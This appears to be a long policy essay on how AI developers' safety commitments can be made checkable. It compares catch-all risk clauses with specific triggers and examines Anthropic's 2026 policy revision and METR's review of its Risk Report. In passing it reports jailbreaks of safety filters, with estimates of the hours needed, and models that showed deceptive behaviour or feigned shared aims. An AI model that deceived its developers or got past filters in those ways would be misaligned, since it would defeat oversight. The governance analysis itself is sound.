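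*Contributions of Oliver Hart and Bengt Holmström to Contract Theory* distinguishes two ways a contract can fall short. In the first, which economists call moral hazard, one party can't see what the other is doing. In the second, the contract is incomplete because the parties can't describe the relevant circumstances or verify them to a third party. In both cases, the contract can't enforce the desired behaviour directly and has to work through incentives, such as money, career prospects or a change in who controls the decision. If a clause depends on unverifiable facts and no such incentive supports it, the party it is meant to restrain loses nothing by ignoring it.

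Eric Maskin, Jean Tirole and other economists questioned the foundations of this theory. They argued that if both parties know a fact, they can in principle agree on a procedure in which each reports it and would be worse off lying, so that a court can rely on the reports. Hart and Moore (1998), in *Foundations of incomplete contracts*, replied with a model meant to make the theory rigorous. This dispute matters less for safety frameworks than for ordinary contracts, because the critics' procedure needs two parties who both know the fact, and the public doesn't know what a developer's managers believe about a model. Some employees do, but the company didn't make the promise to them, and it pays their salaries.

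### One release under two promises

Suppose a developer has promised to act whenever risk appears unacceptable to it. The chief executive reads the test results for a new model, privately concludes that the risk is unacceptable, releases the model anyway and announces that the company judged the risk acceptable. To prove a breach, an auditor would have to establish:

- what level of risk the company regarded as unacceptable before the release;
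- whose judgement counted as the company's, if the chief executive and the safety staff disagreed;
- what that person believed, from messages, minutes or testimony;
- that the person still believed it on the day of release, and had not changed their mind because of a new safeguard or a late test result;
- that the company's response fell short of "acting", given that it may have held a meeting or added a filter.

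The chief executive's belief is probably the hardest of these to prove. A careful executive would not write it down, and one who sincerely thought the risk was low would leave the same public record as one who lied about it. The drafter could make the clause depend on the actual risk instead of the company's opinion. The auditor would then not have to prove what anyone believed, but would have to measure the risk and show that it exceeded an acceptable level, and nobody has agreed on what that level is.

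Now suppose the developer had promised not to release any model that scored above 60 per cent on a named biology test until a named filter blocked 99 per cent of a fixed set of harmful requests. The auditor would need only the score, the filter's results and the release date, not the chief executive's private opinion. All three would be on record, and the auditor could rerun both tests. The company could still cheat by testing half-heartedly, because a model can show more ability when testers prompt it differently or give it better tools, as Karnofsky notes. But an auditor with access to the model could test it more thoroughly and compare the results.

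The narrow promise doesn't cover every danger. If the chief executive had been worried about cyberattacks, the auditor would correctly report that the company had kept its promise, even though the dangerous model was still on sale.

### Cheap promises and interested judges

Defenders of specific triggers also object that a developer can write a broad clause in an afternoon, and that a grader looking for coverage of unlisted risks may give credit for it whether or not the company means it. A careless company can add the clause as easily as a careful one, so it doesn't help anyone tell them apart. A specific trigger takes more work, because the developer has to build the test and have the safeguards ready by the time a model passes it.

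Some of the best evidence that checkable commitments have benefits comes from Karnofsky, who led the effort to drop Anthropic's if-then structure. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he credits the old policy with making Anthropic's models more resistant to jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into ignoring its restrictions). Researchers developed new filters largely because of pressure from the policy. Other teams then had to build the filters into live products, keep their running costs low, deal with customers whose harmless requests were blocked, and rule on requests for exemptions. Karnofsky is unsure whether the result justified the effort, but he thinks that without the policy only some people would have made jailbreak resistance a priority, and the defences would have been weak. A promise to "strongly consider" safety measures would probably not have had the same effect.

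How much protection the filters gave is disputed. In the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, guessed that about ten hours of effort would get past the restrictions on basically any model. But his example involved a chemical weapon, which the filters did not cover at the time. A researcher who had broken through the biological filters estimated that doing so took around 40 hours and added that the flaw had since been patched.

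Another objection is that a broad clause lets the developer judge itself. The company decides whether the risk is too high just when it has the most to gain from a release. If it set the condition years earlier, it made part of that decision before it knew how much it would lose by delaying. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* imagines a commitment written in 2020 to pause if AI showed what looked like deceptive behaviour or pretended to share its developers' aims. Models have since done these things, or nearly done them, and development continued. This may show that standards slip when nobody writes them down, although it may also show that people in 2020 would have chosen a poor trigger. Chris Painter of METR raised a similar worry about Anthropic's 2026 revision of its Responsible Scaling Policy. He warned TIME of a "frog-boiling" effect, in which danger rises slowly and no single moment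 sets off an alarm (reproduced in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, 2026).

Broad clauses may also make it harder for employees to object. Under the biology promise above, an engineer can tell a manager that the model scored 64 and the limit is 60. Under the catch-all clause, the same engineer has to argue that a more senior person, who may well have more information, has judged badly. Anthropic's staff can report possible violations of its policy through an anonymous channel, as Williams and Freund describe, but this helps only if the policy makes definite commitments. METR wanted any developer that used an escape clause to tell its employees, its board and state authorities explicitly that its scaling was no longer safe. A developer that judges a risk acceptable does not have to tell them this.

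### The dispute over Anthropic's pledge

When Anthropic dropped its pause pledge in February 2026, many people complained that it had presented the pledge as firm. In 2023, Anthropic had told the UK's AI Safety Summit that if a system showed certain dangerous capabilities, "we will not deploy it or train more powerful models" until safeguards were in place. Sarah Myers West, quoted in the AI Now Institute's *Anthropic loosens safety pledge to compete with its AI peers*, had thought the policy meant Anthropic would stop building its tools if it believed it could no longer control them.

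Mowshowitz collected the complaints and the replies. Habryka reported that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy "binds them to a mast", as Ulysses was bound to resist the Sirens. Ruben Bloom recalled employees telling him in 2022 not to worry so much because Anthropic would not push the frontier of AI. When the company abandoned that position, the scaling policy became the new reassurance, and now that policy had not held either. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh accused Anthropic and its staff of using the pledge's apparent firmness to dismiss critics, to recruit people worried about safety, and to argue for voluntary commitments when governments were more open to strict regulation. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI companies, wrote that he would feel betrayed if he had ever believed the policy.

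Hardly any of these critics thought Anthropic should pause just because it had promised to. Habryka called the old policy "obviously unworkable" and thought the company was right to abandon it, but he also thought a company that breaks a promise should be held accountable.

Anthropic's staff gave different replies. Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer, denied that the company was making a U-turn and said it wouldn't help anyone if Anthropic stopped training models while competitors went ahead. Sam Bowman admitted that the company had misjudged how the political environment would develop, but argued that the new commitments still had some weight because they offered more verifiable transparency. Drake Thomas conceded the most, writing that much of the first policy's text and many employees' statements had made the commitments sound far more ironclad than they turned out to be. He called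 this poor judgement and included himself in the criticism. But he also argued that no version had made clear what "commitment" meant in a document the company expected to amend.

Karnofsky accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. He said the policy had always allowed for revision, and that a voluntary pause had never been a core goal of such policies. His earlier writing largely supports this. The Carnegie Endowment paper suggested that developers reserve the right to stop following their commitments if a less careful rival was close to building more capable models, and METR's 2023 post included a similar exception.

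The sharpest argument was over a comment Hubinger had made years earlier. A critic had complained that Anthropic's policy did not make clear when the company "would actually pause", and Hubinger had answered that the conditions were "very clear" and that the critic evidently hadn't read them. Habryka cited this in the *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* thread as an example of staff presenting the policy as binding. Hubinger replied that he had described what the text required and had never said it would stay the same. Habryka compared this to a website that tells a user its privacy policy forbids sharing private messages, then changes the policy a week later and shares them.

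Hubinger's reply accurately describes what he said. But anyone who asks when a company would pause wants to predict what it will do, and his answer would have misled them. Most of the other evidence about what staff said comes from private conversations, which outsiders can't check. Thomas thought Hubinger's comment was a poor example but expected that similar things had happened, which makes Habryka's broader account hard to dismiss.

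### How much is visibility worth?

The dispute points to the main objection to specific triggers: a developer can rewrite a precise promise whenever it likes. Habryka argued that a pause ultimately depended on whether Anthropic's leadership thought it was a good idea, because if they didn't, they would change the policy. Precise wording makes it obvious when a developer abandons a promise, but doesn't prevent it.

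This visibility still has some value. If Anthropic had promised only to act on unacceptable risk, it could have applied that promise more leniently without changing the wording, and outsiders would probably not have known. Because the pledge was more specific, the company had to publish a new text, explain itself and face headlines about broken promises. Employees, regulators and critics could adjust their expectations before the company had to decide whether to honor the pledge for a particular model. The old policy may also have delayed the change. Karnofsky wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that he first pushed for the new version in February 2025 and that the process was "very long and effortful". In May 2025, while the old policy was still in force, Anthropic activated the stricter safeguards that policy required.

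A simple model shows where visibility stops helping. Let *G* be what a developer gains by breaking a promise, *L* what it loses if outsiders find out, and *p* the probability that they do. A developer that cares only about these gains and losses keeps the promise if

*pL* > *G*

Suppose a developer would gain $30 million (*G*) by breaking a commitment and lose $100 million (*L*) if the breach came to light. If the commitment is a catch-all clause and the chance of discovery (*p*) is one in ten, the expected loss is $10 million, so the developer breaks it. If a specific trigger raises that chance to nine in ten, the expected loss is $90 million, so the developer keeps the commitment. But the expected loss can't exceed $100 million, because *p* can't exceed 1. If breaking the commitment is worth $1 billion, the developer will break it however precise the wording is.

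Anthropic's record roughly fits this model, although the company says it was also weighing the danger of letting less careful rivals lead. It kept the promise of stricter safeguards, which it says it could implement "at reasonable costs". It dropped the promise that applied to more capable models, even though everyone was certain to notice. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to reach the security that promise required in time without pausing, possibly for years, or slowing down almost as much. Checkable promises therefore seem able to get companies to take moderately burdensome precautions, but not to accept a long pause that would let competitors pull ahead.

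Public anger also penalizes companies unevenly, since it falls mainly on those that have promised something. One reader of Mowshowitz was distressed that people were punishing Anthropic for breaking its safety promises more than they punished OpenAI, which in this reader's view had never taken safety seriously. Even if that view is unfair to OpenAI, another developer could reasonably conclude that promising very little is safer.

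The argument for visibility has another gap, because outsiders could easily see that Anthropic had changed its text but would have struggled to tell whether a model had met one of the old conditions. Anthropic itself found its thresholds "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". By 2026, its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing did not show that the risk was high, which is the weakness of Karnofsky's easy exam. Anthropic supported a longer laboratory trial, but its results were also ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

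Anthropic applied the safeguards anyway, as a precaution. The trigger worked, but only because the company chose to be cautious when it was unsure. This counts against the original argument that people who disagree about risk can at least agree on when a condition has been met. A developer could avoid the ambiguity by tying the trigger to a test score alone, as in the biology example. But it would then sometimes have to add safeguards to a harmless model, and it might miss a dangerous one that scored 59.

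The designers of if-then commitments did not expect visibility to be enough. METR wrote in 2023 that voluntary commitments would not adequately contain the risks, and it wanted safeguards against rushed or opaque changes to a developer's policy. Karnofsky expected success to depend on qualified outside auditors and on regulation. Hubinger now thinks people should put less weight on the case for these policies, because that case relied on governments turning them into law, which he considers extremely unlikely.

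A law could make a broken promise easier to detect and more expensive. It could also slow a developer's changes to its promises. SB 53 lets a developer justify a material change after making it. If a legislature instead required six months' notice before a developer could weaken a trigger, a company could still abandon its promise, but not just as a new model was about to reach that trigger.

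## The case for a general duty to act on unacceptable risk

Six months' notice would make a trigger harder to weaken, but it would not address a danger that no trigger covers. Supporters of a general duty argue that nobody can list in advance all the serious risks of a technology that changes every few months, so somebody must have a duty to use judgement. Legal scholars worked out much of this argument decades ago when writing about subjects such as pilots' licences and bank charters.

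### When it pays to decide in advance

Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, argued that rules usually cost more to write, because lawmakers have to study the problem first. Standards tend to cost more to apply, because people must work out what the standard means for them before they act, and a court may have to work it out again later.

The choice then depends heavily on how many cases there will be. Suppose a rule costs *R* to write and *r* to apply to each case, while a standard costs *S* to write and *s* to apply. The rule is cheaper overall if the number of cases, *k*, is large enough:

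*k* > (*R* − *S*) / (*s* − *r*)

If a precise rule costs $2 million to write and $10,000 per case to apply, and a vague standard costs $100,000 to write and $200,000 per case to apply, the two cost the same at ten cases. A traffic authority with millions of drivers should write the rule. If only three cases will arise, the rule costs about $2 million in total and the standard $700,000. Varied cases have much the same effect as rare ones, because an agency that faces a different problem each time needs a new rule for each one and uses it only once or twice.

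Kaplow also expects people to follow rules more closely than standards when they can easily find out what the rules require. A developer that has promised only to avoid unacceptable risk has to guess how someone will later judge the release.

In Kaplow's analysis, an adjudicator decides what a standard requires. A voluntary framework may have no outside adjudicator, and under most catch-all clauses the developer writes the standard, acts under it and judges the result. Kaplow's analysis therefore supports a general duty that a court or regulator applies more strongly than it supports a company's promise to judge itself.

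Kaplow separates the timing of the decision from its level of detail. A rule can be as crude as a single speed limit or as elaborate as a tax code. If a biology trigger catches the wrong models, the developer could write a more detailed trigger instead of leaving the matter to later judgement. But extra detail doesn't help with a danger the drafter never thought of.

### Precise wording that fits badly

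Nine years before Kaplow, Diver's *The Optimal Precision of Administrative Rules* divided precision into three qualities. A rule is transparent if its words have well-defined and widely accepted meanings. It is accessible if people can apply it without too much effort. It is congruent if it produces the behaviour the policymaker wanted.

Diver's example is a policymaker who wants commercial pilots to retire once the risk of letting them fly outweighs the cost of replacing them. One draft rule bars anyone over 60. Everyone understands it, but it grounds many safe pilots and may leave some dangerous ones flying. Another bars anyone who "poses an unreasonable risk of an accident". This sounds like what the policymaker wants, but people will interpret it in very different ways. A third consists of tables that combine age, experience, blood pressure, eyesight and other measurements. The tables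 may sort pilots accurately, but they take a lot of work to use.

A catch-all clause resembles the "unreasonable risk" draft, and a trigger based on one test score resembles the age limit. Diver warns that greater transparency may replace errors of misapplication with errors of misspecification. With a test-score trigger, auditors would stop disagreeing about whether a model had met the condition, but the condition might cover the wrong models.

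How much this matters depends on the subject. Diver expects drafters of licensing standards to care more about congruence and less about transparency than drafters of prohibitions, because licensing decisions are relatively infrequent and require predictions about large and complex matters, such as how a new competitor will affect a market. A decision to release a powerful model is similar. Diver also favours flexible or intricate formulas when mistakes are very harmful, as missing a catastrophic risk would be.

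But Diver also expects highly transparent rules for harmful conduct that is easy to hide, such as the unsafe transport of hazardous chemicals. A developer can train a model and use it internally without outsiders knowing, so by this reasoning a general duty is easier to defend for public releases than for what a developer does internally before release.

Diver's account also complicates METR's hope that people who disagreed about AI risk could agree on if-then commitments. Diver expects rulemakers with different values to prefer phrases like "unreasonable risk", because such phrases leave them less to agree on. A catch-all clause might therefore win support even more easily than a trigger, though largely by postponing the disagreement.

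### Are major releases rare and varied?

Major releases are rare compared with traffic offences. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) suggest in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* that the risks could stem largely from a few high-stakes decisions, such as whether to start a large training run or release a model.

The decisions also vary. Anthropic recalls that language models were essentially chat interfaces when it wrote its first policy in September 2023. By February 2026 they could browse the web, run code, operate computers and carry out multi-step tasks, and each new capability had brought new risks. A drafter in 2023 could hardly have written good triggers for all of those risks.

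Other parts of a release are repetitive. Developers must check whether each new model could help an amateur make a biological weapon, and once the model is on sale, its filters have to sort a constant stream of requests. Rules for these tasks are used often, but they also go out of date, as Anthropic's quick biology tests did when its models began to pass most of them. Kaplow's comparison depends on how many cases a rule covers before somebody has to rewrite it. On the invented figures above, a test that lasted for two releases would be worth writing if twelve companies shared it, but not for one company alone.

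So the argument from rarity and variety applies mainly to whatever is new about a release. It supports adding a general duty to specific triggers, but gives little reason to drop the triggers for dangers that come up with every release. Rarity also makes the general duty harder to clarify. Courts clarify a standard by deciding many cases and publishing their reasons, whereas a few release decisions a year, argued mostly in private, would give "unacceptable risk" very little settled meaning.

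### Fixed thresholds inside Anthropic

Karnofsky's 2026 account of why Anthropic rewrote its policy is some of the best evidence of how fixed thresholds affect a company from within. The old policy required Anthropic to pause or slow down if it found that a model had crossed the next thresholds, for weapons or automated AI research, before stronger safeguards were ready. Its leadership thought it reasonably probable that its models would reach these capabilities within two years. Karnofsky thought a pause would badly damage the company and bring the public little benefit.

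Karnofsky therefore felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked the relevant capabilities or that safeguards were on track. He doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable calls. He led the rewrite, so he has a reason to make the old policy look bad. But admitting that staff felt pressure to underrate dangers doesn't flatter Anthropic, which makes the admission more believable.

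Karnofsky also worries that if the people carrying out a safeguard think it is unreasonable, they may do whatever technically satisfies the text and lose sight of its purpose.

Karnofsky also complains that thresholds can tie effort to poorly chosen goals. Anthropic's policy led it to concentrate on protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model, partly by limiting how fast data could leave its systems. Karnofsky thinks those limits were a pretty good bet, but he fears that the company neglected duller improvements that would have helped against many kinds of attack. Staff also disagreed about what the security standard required. Some believed it had to stop even skilled employees with authorised access from stealing the weights, which Karnofsky considers unrealistic in the time available. Others thought it required less, and he thinks Anthropic probably met that lower standard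 even without the data limits.

He concludes that public goals work best when they are ambitious but achievable, just as someone running five kilometres will get a better time by trying to beat a personal record than by trying to beat the world record.

Only some of Karnofsky's points support a general duty. The pressure to underrate capabilities came from the pause that a high rating would trigger. If a catch-all clause required a pause whenever risk was unacceptable, managers would feel the same pressure to call the risk acceptable. His evidence here counts against severe automatic consequences more than against precise wording. His complaints about following the letter of the policy and about poor goals do favour a general duty, because a developer that has promised to act on unacceptable risk can stop spending money on a safeguard that turns out to matter less than another.

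### Neither shown safe nor shown dangerous

Karnofsky describes a "grey zone" that begins when a developer can no longer make a good case that risk is low and ends only when it can make a broadly compelling case that risk is high. In 2023, he and METR imagined a single line that companies would cross late enough to convince governments of the danger but early enough to avoid creating much risk themselves. He now thinks they were wrong.

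Anthropic's models entered this zone for biological risk in May 2025, and Karnofsky believes they were still in it in February 2026. He expects such periods to last a long time, and he thinks a company that paused alone during one would probably look "deluded and over-alarmist" and would encourage its rivals.

A general duty could have one advantage over a fixed threshold in this period, because managers who are unsure could add moderate safeguards without first declaring that a model had crossed a line. But the word "unacceptable" is ambiguous. If it means that the developer can't show the risk is low, the duty applied to Anthropic's models from May 2025. If it means that somebody has shown the risk is high, the duty still did not apply in February 2026. Unless the drafter said who carried the burden of proof, honest readers could disagree about whether the duty applied between those dates.

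### Flexibility without a duty

Karnofsky wants companies to use flexible judgement and report publicly on the risks, their goals and their progress, with outside reviewers checking the reports. He is not arguing for a catch-all clause. He can imagine circumstances in which Anthropic should pause alone, and has described some of them in a private document. But he has "very low confidence" that he could turn them into a sound commitment, which is the kind of promise a binding general duty would contain.

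He admits that a company free to do the right thing is also free to do nothing. He hopes that outsiders will compare companies' actual reports and press the weaker ones to improve. A little evidence from inside Anthropic suggests that reporting can restrain a company. After it published a report on its safeguards in May 2025, staff who were considering a change to the filters often heard that they would have to explain it in the next update. This made it more awkward to weaken the filters, though staff were still allowed to.

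Karnofsky comes much closer to a general duty when he discusses regulation. If governments had the political will, he would want a system inspired by the US regulation of medicines. Developers would have to make a case, covering certain topics, that risks were low, but they would have flexibility in how they made it. That would be a binding general duty with the burden of proof on the developer. He objects to one company taking on this duty when its competitors do not.

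### Dangers nobody has anticipated

*Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), makes a more fundamental criticism of lists. MIRI has long warned about advanced AI, but Collman, Rogero and Brewer speak for themselves in the paper, not for the whole institute. They reviewed five frameworks from December 2023 to March 2025 and compared developers to people walking into a minefield, who need to avoid the mines they can detect, get better at detecting mines, and avoid the mines they can't yet detect. They found that most frameworks attempted the first task, some touched on the second, and almost none addressed the third.

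Meta, for example, considered a catastrophe only if it could identify a causal pathway to it and define a scenario it could simulate. Collman and colleagues accept that a failed search for a pathway is some evidence that none exists, but they object to ignoring every danger for which the search fails. In its 2023 framework, OpenAI promised to look for unknown categories of catastrophic risk and to track them "as they emerge". Collman and colleagues welcome this but consider it inadequate, because a new kind of danger could do its damage before anyone identified it.

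They also point out that capabilities tend to increase together. A model that crosses a listed threshold may also have crossed unlisted ones, and the safeguards for the listed danger may not help against the others. This limits Karnofsky's earlier argument that different dangers call for the same safeguards.

Companies and regulators have since addressed some of these criticisms. Anthropic now reports on overall risk, and the EU Code requires its signatories to look for risks beyond the named categories. But Collman and colleagues also want each developer to estimate the total risk, including the risk from pathways that nobody has identified, and to stop if the total is too high. They would accept even a rough guess, such as a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe by some unanticipated route, because a 20 per cent chance and a 0.2 per cent chance call for very different decisions. They believe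 that frontier research is very likely to end in an extinction-level disaster, but a reader can reject that belief and still accept that a list of risks will miss some.

Other industries set numerical limits on risk. Koessler and colleagues cite American aviation, where the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. A similar limit for AI would give "unacceptable" a definite meaning and make it harder for managers to relax the standard when a release depended on it. But they consider estimates of AI risk highly unreliable and warn that a numerical limit could encourage developers to produce artificially low estimates. They recommend using such limits mainly to help set capability thresholds, which would then guide most decisions.

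That is sensible advice for known dangers, but following it produces another list. A developer can't set a capability threshold for a danger it hasn't imagined. It could guess from how often earlier models had surprised its testers, but the guess would be very rough, and the people making it would usually work for the company that wanted to release the model.

### How much does a clause add?

A small model helps to test the claim that a catch-all clause makes a framework more robust. For an unlisted risk, the chance that a developer acts in time is

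*P* = *n* × *u* × *a*

Here *n* is the chance the developer notices the risk, *u* is the chance it then judges the risk unacceptable, and *a* is the chance it acts on that judgement. The figures below are illustrative, not estimates of any company's behaviour.

Suppose a developer has a closed list of risks and does not actively search for others. It has a 20 per cent chance (*n*) of noticing an unlisted danger and a 50 per cent chance of judging it unacceptable. It has no duty to act, but there is a 40 per cent chance (*a*) that it would do so anyway. A catch-all clause raises *a* to 60 per cent. An active search by staff and outside experts raises *n* to 70 per cent.

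| | No active search | Active search |
|---|---|---|
| Closed list | 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 4% | 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 14% |
| Catch-all clause | 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 6% | 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 21% |

The clause adds two percentage points without a search and seven with one, because a developer that searches finds more dangers to act on. A search without the clause adds ten points. Even if the clause guaranteed perfect judgement and certain action, a developer that noticed only one unlisted danger in five could act on at most 20 per cent of them.

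These results depend on *n* being low, and for some unlisted risks it isn't. OpenAI knew about persuasion when it dropped that risk from the Preparedness Framework, and Anthropic's March 2025 policy mentioned persuasion but made no commitments about it. If *n* is 100 per cent and the other figures stay the same, a closed list gives a 20 per cent chance of action and a catch-all clause gives 30 per cent. The clause is therefore more useful against dangers a company knows about but has left off its list than against those it has never considered.

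If nobody could notice a danger before it caused a disaster, *n* is zero, and neither a clause nor a search helps. Such a danger is the undetectable mine in Collman and colleagues' comparison. The only protection is a precaution that doesn't depend on noticing the danger, such as a wide safety margin or a decision not to build the model. A general duty could require such precautions if it applied to estimated total risk, but the duty would then depend on the rough guesses described above.

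The model leaves out false alarms. A developer that searches harder for risks and acts more often will sometimes delay a harmless AI model, and Karnofsky fears that burdensome precautions with little benefit turn people against safety work in general.

It also treats the three chances as independent, which they may not be. Managers who know they must act on an unacceptable risk may become slower to call any risk unacceptable, as Karnofsky's account of the old thresholds suggests. Suppose the clause raises *a* from 40 to 60 per cent but this reluctance lowers *u* from 50 to 30 per cent. Without a search, the chance of action is then 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.6, or 3.6 per cent, slightly less than under the closed list. Managers could also lower *n* by looking less hard. A drafter who strengthens the duty to act therefore also needs a way to make the company search and record its conclusions.

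## The case that procedure can make a general duty checkable

A drafter can leave open what counts as "unacceptable" and still require a company to search for dangers and keep records. An auditor with no opinion on how dangerous a model is can then establish whether the developer looked for new risks, who decided what to do about them, when, and for what stated reasons. The auditor can start with the company's records instead of having to prove what a chief executive privately believed, as a bare catch-all clause would require.

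Suppose a developer's framework lists biological and cyber risks, and in April an employee notices that a model due for release in June is unusually good at changing voters' minds. No specific trigger covers persuasion. The steps the framework set in advance determine whether an outsider can later find out how the company handled the warning.

### Making the company look

A scheduled search is a promise to look for risks outside the list at set intervals, such as every three months, and to record what the searchers considered. Two readers will agree on what this requires, and the record gives an outsider facts to check. But the searchers could meet the requirement by spending an hour writing down three familiar dangers. A drafter can specify inputs, such as incident reports or open-ended tests by people who haven't seen the existing list. Even then, an auditor couldn't easily tell whether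 a better team would have found the persuasion problem.

Scheduled reviews may also come too late, so a framework can name events that trigger a review. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for an imaginary developer, gives good examples. In the November 2025 version, the developer runs quick evaluations after each doubling of "effective compute", which combines computing power with the efficiency of the algorithms. It also runs them after each later phase of training, and before giving the model new tools, letting more teams use it or relying on it for significant internal operations. The company's systems will have dates for most of these events, which an auditor can compare with the evaluation dates.

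Anthropic's equivalent is looser. Its Responsible Scaling Policy requires it to publish a separate analysis within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks, from misalignment or automated research, than those it has already analysed in public. The 30 days begin only when the company makes that determination, so managers can put it off without missing a deadline. Any list of events can also leave out a danger; for example, an unchanged model might become dangerous because customers learn to combine it with other software.

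### Making someone decide

Naming the person who decides clarifies part of what the commitment requires, because the auditor no longer has to work out whose judgement counted as the company's. The employee who noticed the persuasion problem also knows whom to tell. But a chief executive who needs the release is still a poor judge of it.

The framework can require the responsible officer to write a dated finding that states whether the risk is acceptable, what evidence supports this and what would change the conclusion. This is probably the most useful of the devices, because an outside auditor can compare the stated reasons with the test results that existed on that date. An officer who secretly thinks the risk is too high would have to make a false statement in writing to call it acceptable, and colleagues may contradict it. However, a sincere finding satisfies the duty even if its reasoning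 is poor.

A company might release a model without writing the finding, then say it was still considering the matter. A default of delay closes this gap by forbidding the release until the finding exists. If the model came out on 12 June and the finding is dated 20 June, an auditor can tell from the dates alone that the developer broke its promise, however safe the model was. The default works less well for internal use, which often spreads through a company gradually. The default also shifts commercial pressure onto whoever has to sign the finding, much like the pressure Karnofsky felt under Anthropic's old thresholds.

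A drafter still has to decide who loses when the evidence is unclear. Suppose the developer accepts up to a 2 per cent chance of serious harm, and the evidence fits anything from 0.5 to 8 per cent. Nobody can show whether the risk is acceptable, so the model is released if critics have the burden of proof and held back if the developer has it. Putting the burden on the developer, as British workplace law does for some of an employer's duties, therefore makes clear what the commitment requires in Karnofsky's grey zone.

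The developer would normally try to meet this burden with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Somebody has to judge whether the argument succeeds, and developers will rarely conclude that their own arguments have failed.

An outside reviewer with full access sees what the company's decision-makers saw, including facts too sensitive to publish, and can judge whether their finding follows from the evidence. The public then has to trust the reviewer, who can also misjudge a model.

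### Clauses that can only add precautions

These steps make the general duty easier to check, but a badly worded general duty can weaken the specific triggers beside it. The earlier promise, for example, bars the company from releasing any model that scores above 60 per cent on a biology test until a filter blocks 99 per cent of harmful requests. A one-way clause might add to that promise by requiring further precautions whenever the company finds a risk unacceptable, while a two-way clause might let the company depart from the promise whenever it judges the overall risk acceptable.

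Let *T* mean that the model exceeded the score, *F* that the filter met its standard, and *J* that the company judged the overall risk acceptable. With the one-way clause, a release breaks the biology promise if

*T* and not *F*

With the two-way clause, it does so only if

*T* and not *F* and not *J*

Suppose a company releases a model that scored 64, with a filter that blocks 90 per cent of the requests. In the first case, it has plainly broken the promise. In the second, the auditor has to find out whether anyone made a judgement, who made it and when, which brings back all the difficulties of the bare catch-all clause. The trigger is worded the same way in both cases, but in the second an outsider can't check it from the test results alone.

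Anthropic's policy contains both kinds of wording. Its general text on pausing can only add precautions. But for the safeguards described in its Risk Reports, Anthropic promises to keep to the description or to "track and report noteworthy changes and deviations". This allows departures but is still partly checkable, because hiding a noteworthy one would be a breach. Drafters who want flexibility do less harm by requiring each departure to be reported than by allowing unreported exceptions.

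One drawback of one-way wording is that a developer stuck with a badly designed trigger can't appeal to the general clause and has to amend the framework in public. Precautions can also conflict. Tight limits on who can reach a model's files make theft harder, but they may also make outside testing harder, and a company could present either choice as the cautious one. It is safer for the clause to state that it never excuses a listed duty, however the company describes the alternative.

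### What Anthropic's Risk Reports require

Anthropic's Risk Reports combine several of these devices. Anthropic must publish one every three to six months. Each report covers its released models and some internal ones, as of a date no more than 30 days before publication. In each one, Anthropic must explain how it chose which catastrophic risks to assess, what its tests found, how well its safeguards work and how much risk remains. It must also explain whether it believes the benefits justify that risk, and why.

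In each report, Anthropic must also reconsider whether some of its earlier decisions to use models internally still look reasonable. It must report where it departed from its safeguards and where it missed the goals in its published safety roadmap, although Williams and Freund note that Anthropic does not treat those goals as hard commitments.

The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve the report, so outsiders get a dated finding with reasons and two names attached. If Anthropic justifies going ahead largely on the ground that its models add little to the danger from other developers' models, the board must also approve, along with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees that appoints some of the company's directors. The extra approvals are a sensible use of procedure because this justification is the most open to abuse.

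Nothing in Anthropic's Risk Report procedure delays or stops a release because a finding is missing. Anthropic doesn't publish a Risk Report with each release, so a model can be on sale for months before one covers it. The company does publish a system card with each release, and it promises a separate risk analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model.

External review is compulsory only if the report covers a model that Anthropic concludes has crossed its threshold for automated AI research and the public version also omits so much that a reader couldn't meaningfully assess the company's conclusions. The first condition is circular, because an outside reviewer might be the one to discover that a model has crossed the threshold, but the policy guarantees a review only after Anthropic has reached that conclusion itself. Since April 2026, the trust has been able to request a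 review on its own authority. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the trust had not done so for the August report.

Anthropic selects the reviewers after consulting the board and with the trust's approval. They need relevant expertise and may not have a financial interest in the company or close personal ties to its staff. Anthropic sends them the report within a week of giving it to the board, redacted only for legal reasons, and asks for public comments within 30 days. The comments cover the evidence, the reasoning, any disagreements and whether the public redactions are fair. Reviewers don't approve or block anything, and the policy doesn't require the chief executive to wait for their comments.

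The annual third-party review is narrower because the policy limits it to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". The reviewer could confirm that a report came out on time with the right approvals, but would not examine whether its conclusions were sound.

### What the reviewers found in 2026

The February 2026 Risk Report shows why that limit matters. Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 and the company's weaker models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research. Most of the relevant tests had become too easy for its models, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The most important question was whether Opus 4.6, with modest improvements to the software around it, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months.

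METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that the lowest answer available in Anthropic's survey of 16 employees was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 per cent. Even if all 16 had chosen it, they could have meant 1 per cent or 49 per cent. The survey's title and wording also suggested which answer the company expected. Five employees initially gave a higher answer, and Anthropic followed up with them individually. METR saw no sign of strong pressure, but it received only summaries of those conversations.

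Anthropic then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. In correspondence, METR learned that one of the five participants had never directly answered the question. METR (2026) originally treated this as a significant fault in the report, but removed the point from an updated version of its review because it expected Anthropic to correct the report.

METR also objected to the reasoning. Anthropic had argued that the model couldn't fully automate AI research, but METR pointed out that AI could speed up progress dramatically while humans still chose the direction. On the report's evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests and months of public use without credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field.

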